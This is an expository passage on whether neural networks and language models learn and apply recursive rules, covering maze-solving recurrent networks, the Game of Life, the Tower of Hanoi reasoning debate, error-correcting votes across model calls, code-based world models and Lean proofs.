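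*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proposes testing whether a model correctly assigns "was" a higher probability than "were" after a beginning such as "The report that the senators that the journalist interviewed criticised". Researchers can vary the depth of nesting and make each noun singular or plural independently. The errors would show which nouns influence the model's choice of verb, and sentences nested more deeply than those in training would show whether the model can extend the rule.

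Writing out its reasoning, as a person might with pencil and paper, raised Claude's accuracy on simple questions about implausible sentences with six levels of nesting from 43 to 92 percent. Claude may already have had the rule but been unable to apply it enough times before answering. Or it may have learned a separate procedure for taking sentences apart, which it uses only when it writes out the steps.

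## Applying one rule many times: loops, written steps and programs

Most transformers and convolutional networks have different weights in every layer, so they must learn a repeated step separately in each layer, and a task may need more steps than the network has layers. Engineers can avoid both problems by running the same layers repeatedly, by letting a model write down each intermediate state, or by having it write the rule as a program.

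### Training on small mazes and solving large ones

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) built convolutional networks that run one block of four layers many times with the same weights. They trained these networks to mark the shortest path through mazes drawn as 9×9 images, then tested them on 13×13 mazes. A network trained with 20 repetitions solved about half of the larger mazes, and more than 70 percent when it ran five more. Ordinary networks of the same depth, which have no block to repeat, did worse.

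The same study trained networks to report, after every bit of a 32-bit string, whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. On 40-bit strings, ordinary networks got about a quarter of the strings completely right. Networks with a repeated block got more than 90 percent completely right when they ran for long enough. Their answers settled in order from the first bit to the last, as expected if the networks carried the parity along the string.

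Running these networks for too long, however, made their answers worse. Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2022) called this overthinking in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* and fixed it with two changes. They gave the network the original maze again at every repetition, so that it always had access to the problem. During training, they let the network run for a random number of repetitions, then trained it to reach the solution from that point. Like the noise that steadied the learned simulators, this training teaches a network to recover from its own errors.

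With both changes, networks trained on 9×9 mazes solved 97 percent of 59×59 mazes. Without the repeated input, they solved almost none. The networks with both changes also solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201×201, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel. One network solved an 801×801 maze in 20,000 repetitions, the equivalent of about 100,000 layers. In another test, the researchers ran a network on one maze for 50 repetitions and then replaced its activations with those from a different maze. The network recovered and solved the original maze.

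### The rule that the maze network learned

One would expect this success on larger cases from a recursive rule, but the rule need not be the one for shortest paths. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) compared Bansal and colleagues' network with a simple method called dead-end filling. A square is a dead end if it has only one open neighbour and is neither the start nor the finish. The method fills in dead ends, and because this can turn the next square into a dead end, it repeats until none are left.

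The method leaves only the path from start to finish in a maze without loops. It never fills in a loop, because every square on the loop has at least two open neighbours. The network's training mazes had no loops, so both rules give the same answer on all of them.

Knutson and colleagues ran the network on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, many of them with loops. Its output matched dead-end filling on 98.8 percent of the mazes, including some where dead-end filling gives the wrong answer. The network therefore seems to have learned a recursive rule that extends to very large mazes but differs from the intended one. Wu suspects a similar failure in KataGo, where a procedure that is correct for tree-shaped chains goes wrong on loops.

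Even dead-end filling doesn't describe the network completely. In every training maze, the start had exactly one open neighbour. When Knutson and colleagues allowed more than one, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100 to 72 percent, although dead-end filling solves these mazes. New networks trained on data that included some loops solved far more mazes with loops but did worse on larger mazes, and the researchers couldn't find an algorithm that described them.

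### Two layers for Sudoku

Repeating layers also lets a very small network solve hard puzzles. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which keeps a draft answer and a separate array of working notes. Its two layers update the notes six times and then the answer once. The model repeats this cycle three times per round, for up to 16 rounds, so the full computation can be up to 672 layers deep.

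After training on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles, a version with 5 million weights solved 87.4 percent of 423,000 difficult new ones. With four layers and fewer repetitions, for about the same total depth, it solved 79.5 percent. A version with 7 million weights scored 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model, scored 4.9 percent at the time.

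All the Sudoku puzzles were the same size, so these results don't show whether the model could extend a rule to a larger grid. Such models may also not apply the rules of Sudoku step by step. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, the larger network from which Jolicoeur-Martineau developed the tiny one. It could fail on a puzzle with a single empty cell, which is trivial to solve by applying the rules. On harder puzzles, its answers became correct suddenly at one repetition instead of improving steadily.

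Ren and Liu trace the failure on easy puzzles to the model's loop, which sometimes changed the answer after finding it. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) lists several newer designs that train the loop to settle at the solution.

### One step of the Game of Life

A network can also be large enough to represent a repeated rule and still not learn it. Conway's Game of Life takes place on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A cell will be alive at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, or if it is already alive and exactly two of them are. In the example below, X marks a live cell.

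```
before        live neighbours    after
. . . . .     0 1 2 2 1          . . . . .
. . X X .     1 3 3 2 1          . X X X .
. X X . .     1 3 4 4 1          . X . . .
. . X . .     1 3 2 2 0          . X X . .
. . . . .     0 1 1 1 0          . . . . .
```

The centre cell dies because it has four live neighbours. Two dead cells with three live neighbours come to life, and the other four live cells survive.

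A convolutional network needs very few weights to compute this. Let N be the number of live neighbours, let c be 1 if the cell is alive and 0 if it is dead, and let s = 2N + c. The cell will be alive if s is 5, 6 or 7, so its next state is

max(0, 1 − max(0, 5 − s) − max(0, s − 7))

For the centre cell, s is 9 and the formula gives 0. For the dead cell to its upper left, s is 6 and the formula gives 1. Each of the two inner terms needs a 3×3 filter with nine weights and a constant, and combining the terms takes three more numbers. A last layer uses two numbers to turn the result into a probability, bringing the total to 25 numbers.

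Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, showed that a network needs only 23n + 2 weights to predict n steps of the game, and worked out what those weights could be. They then trained 64 networks of each size from random weights, using a million random boards. Only about 5 percent of the smallest networks learned to predict one step, and none learned to predict two or more. Networks with four times as many filters usually learned two steps, but even 24 times as many filters weren't enough to learn three steps reliably. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) also reports no success with the smallest networks at three or more steps.

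A correct set of weights exists, so the failure must come from training. Success depended heavily on the random starting weights. When Springer and Kenyon took starting weights that had led to success and reversed the sign of just one, training failed about 20 percent of the time.

Their networks had separate weights for every step and were trained only on the final board, so they had to learn the same rule several times without examples of a single step. It is much easier to train a network on single steps and apply it repeatedly. This also works better here than for planets, because every cell is either alive or dead, so rounding removes small errors after each step. A network that gets every single step right can therefore run for any number of steps.

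### The Tower of Hanoi

A language model can also repeat a step by writing down each result. This provably increases what it can compute, but it doesn't guarantee that real models will carry out long procedures correctly. In 2025, researchers debated this using the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

The puzzle has three pegs, A, B and C, and n disks of different sizes stacked on A. The player moves one disk at a time, never places a larger disk on a smaller one, and has to get the whole stack to C. The solution is recursive: move the top n − 1 disks to B, move the largest disk to C, then move the n − 1 disks from B to C. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

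M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(0) = 0

This gives 1, 3, 7 and 15 moves for one to four disks, and 2ⁿ − 1 in general. Ten disks take 1,023 moves.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, asked models that reason in writing, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to list all the moves that solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Claude was almost perfect with five disks, but the models began to fail at seven or eight, and their accuracy soon fell to nearly zero. Around the same point, they began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Including the solution method in the prompt made no difference. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises to more complex problems.

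### Long outputs and unsolvable puzzles

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the results partly reflected output limits and unsolvable puzzles. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 13 disks takes some 82,000 tokens, more than the models' limit of 64,000. Models sometimes wrote that they would stop to avoid making the answer too long. In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat. The study's version has no solution for six or more pairs, but the researchers counted every answer to those cases as a failure.

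Shojaee and colleagues then removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks and those with six or more pairs. But they pointed out that the models also failed on puzzles far too small for either problem to arise. Eight disks take only 255 moves, and the first mistake typically came around move 40, which a tendency to keep answers short would not by itself explain. In River Crossing, most models failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

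Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in a small number of trials. In Python, such a program can be as short as this:

```
def hanoi(n, start, target, spare):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, start, spare, target)
        print("disk", n, "from", start, "to", target)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, target, start)
```

The program contains the exact recursive rule and works for any number of disks. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably in the training data, so a model can write one without understanding the puzzle. That is a fair reason not to treat the program as a discovery. But their own experiment can underestimate a model, because a model can have the right rule and still make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves.

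Giving the models the solution method didn't raise their scores, as it should have if they had mainly lacked the rule. This supports the second explanation, that the models seem to have had trouble carrying out the rule many times in a row.

### Small errors and sudden failure

A sudden fall in accuracy might still suggest that a model abandons its method once a puzzle gets too hard. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, show that it needn't. They assume that attention picks out the right tokens with a small error, that this error grows in proportion to the length c of the task, and that the model writes a wrong token once the error passes a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: r, the amount of noise, and q, the number of independent directions in which the model can go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

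accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

The table uses a noise level of r = 0.0001, chosen only for illustration.

| Length of the task | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 63% | 22% | 6% |

Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves in the solution. A model can therefore go from almost perfect accuracy to near zero when three disks are added, even if it uses the same method.

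Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, with 200,000 prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. It usually fitted well, though it failed completely in one case. They also found some evidence that models use inconsistent methods for arithmetic. A good fit removes the main reason for thinking that long puzzles make a model stop reasoning, but it doesn't prove that the errors arise in attention.

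The models in this dispute are from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Current models also routinely write and run code, so they can solve the puzzle by running a program like the one above. The 2025 scores don't show how many moves current models can list correctly without running a program.

### A million moves without a mistake

Models that make occasional errors can still complete very long procedures if something corrects those errors along the way. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used a separate language model call for each move. Each call received only the information needed for that move and returned the move and the new position.

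The puzzle suits this approach because an equivalent rule needs no record of unfinished work. On every other move, starting with the first, the smallest disk goes to the next peg in a fixed cycle. Each move in between is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk in place. Each call can therefore choose the next move from the current position and the previous move.

Meyerson and colleagues also had the model answer each step several times, until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers are the same, the right one wins with probability

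1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If p is 0.99, a model without voting will probably make a mistake within the first hundred moves. Requiring a lead of three votes gives about a one-in-three chance of completing all the moves correctly, and requiring a lead of four raises this to 99 percent. The system also threw away answers with formatting errors, because a model that gets the format wrong is more likely to have got the move wrong. Fairly small models without written reasoning were good enough.

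The experiment shows that a language model can reliably carry out one step of a recursive rule. But people had divided the task into steps, and ordinary code repeated them and counted the votes. The method also requires the model to give the right answer more often than any single wrong one. If a model misjudged one kind of position in the same way every time, voting would select the wrong answer, just as a larger search in Go repeats KataGo's error about loops.

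A model can also fail to learn the step itself. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to predict the next position in several puzzles, then had them continue from their own predictions. After training on stacking puzzles with up to seven blocks, the best model solved 81 percent of those with eight to ten. In the Tower of Hanoi, it solved only the puzzle with one disk.

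Mannem and colleagues argue that a direct mapping from one position to the next can't represent the recursion. That claim seems too strong, because every position on the shortest route has exactly one correct successor. A simpler explanation is a shortage of examples, since they had only 42 Tower of Hanoi puzzles, with up to seven disks, compared with 549 stacking puzzles.

### A fresh start for each subproblem

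Solving each subproblem in a separate call can also affect which rule a model learns. In *How Recursive Language Models Generalize*, Yang, Li and colleagues compared ordinary written reasoning with a recursive model, which starts a new text for each subproblem and passes back only the answer. To evaluate 2 + (3 × 4), for instance, the model would start a new text containing only 3 × 4, work out 12, and return that number to the original calculation.

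Both kinds of model did well on new problems like those in training. On longer or more deeply nested problems, the ordinary model got much worse, while the recursive model remained far more accurate. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to shortcuts. For example, some earlier number in the text might equal the final answer in every training problem. A model that sees the whole text can learn to copy that number instead of solving the subproblem, which a model that sees only the subproblem cannot do.

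They also prove that the ordinary model will prefer such a shortcut when it is shorter than the true rule, under one common account of learning in which a learner chooses the shortest rule that fits its data. Hiding the rest of the text rules out the shortcut, but someone must know in advance that a subproblem's answer depends only on its own description. This is true of arithmetic but often not of ordinary language, where the word "it", for example, may refer to something several sentences back.

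### Writing a game's rules as code

A program can serve as the world model as well as the solution. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind gave a language model the written rules of a game and some recorded play, and had it write Python functions that list the legal moves, update the position and recognise the end of the game. An ordinary search program then used these functions to plan. In 9 of 10 games, this system did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. The researchers had invented four of the games, so the model couldn't have copied programs for them from its training data.

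Unlike MuZero's learned step, such a program doesn't drift, however many moves the search looks ahead. People can also read it and test it on any position. If it finds chains in Go by flood fill, it will find a chain of 199 stones as reliably as a chain of two.

Recorded games can expose a mistake in the code only if the relevant situation occurs in them, so mistakes about rare situations can go unnoticed. For example, a program that left out Go's superko rule would agree with almost every recorded game. Written rules help because they specify what should happen even in situations that nobody has recorded.

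Correct rules also don't guarantee correct judgements. KataGo's search uses the exact rules of Go, which reduces its errors about loops but doesn't remove them.

### Questions about a whole environment

A system that isn't given the rules has to work them out by experiment. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people and models do this. An environment-level query is a question whose answer depends on how the environment works in general, not only on what has happened so far. In the lift example, one such question is whether the lift can get from floor 1 to floor 3 in two moves.

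Their test, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of plant growth and the strategy game Nim. The player first explores a world with no goal or reward and may restart it at any time. One of three tasks follows:

- choosing which of six images fits the hidden part of a scene
- noticing when one of the world's rules has changed
- reaching a given arrangement of the grid

Warrier and colleagues compared 517 people with five models from 2025, including o3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People did better on all three tasks and explored differently. Restarting and deliberately waiting each made up about an eighth of people's actions, but together they made up less than 7 percent of each model's. Claude never restarted in 31 of the 43 worlds. After restarting, people often repeated much of what they had just done, as an experimenter would to check a result. The models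 also tended to keep a rule they had inferred even when later observations contradicted it.

The comparison favours people because the human score is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem, while each model had a single attempt. The researchers chose the 80th percentile because many online participants make little effort. Models also received the grids as lists of colour names, which may make shapes and movement harder to recognise.

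These scores are little guide to current models. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, almost completely solves the ARC-AGI-3 games described in the first section. But Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 often misjudged whether an altered level could still be solved, which is an environment-level query.

### Proofs that cover every case

A program can be run on only a finite number of cases, but a proof can cover infinitely many. Lean is a programming language that checks mathematical proofs and accepts one only if every step follows from the steps before it. Lean defines its basic objects recursively. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. Induction proves that a statement holds for every natural number by showing that it holds for zero, and that if it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1.

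The formula for the Tower of Hanoi is a simple example. With no disks, the puzzle takes 2⁰ − 1 = 0 moves, which is correct. Suppose that n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. By the recursive rule, n + 1 disks then take

2(2ⁿ − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1

The formula therefore holds for every number of disks, including numbers far too large for any computer to list the moves.

By late 2026, AI models write proofs of major research results, and Lean checks these proofs. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof, with a formal version for Lean, of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how closely computers can approximate the best solution to hard problems. Aaronson reports this in the blog post *The Mathocalypse* (2026) and adds that a specialist who had worked on the conjecture for years called the proof's construction completely new.

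Systems built on next-token prediction can use recursive concepts, since they have written proofs by induction that the proof checker Lean accepts. Such a proof has to use the rule itself, because Lean would not accept any collection of examples in its place. A model can fail many times before it succeeds, because Lean rejects its mistakes. But long proofs are far too rare among all possible texts to find by chance, so the model must choose sensible steps most of the time.

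This evidence concerns the whole system, which includes the model, the text it writes and often a checker. A long proof takes thousands of passes through the network, while the text records what the model has proved and what remains. The network could choose each step using the recursive rule, a large set of heuristics, or a mixture of both, and the finished proof would look the same.

The limits on a single pass also remain. A model might prove that flood fill finds every chain on a board of any size, then answer wrongly when asked immediately whether a particular chain of 199 stones has a liberty.
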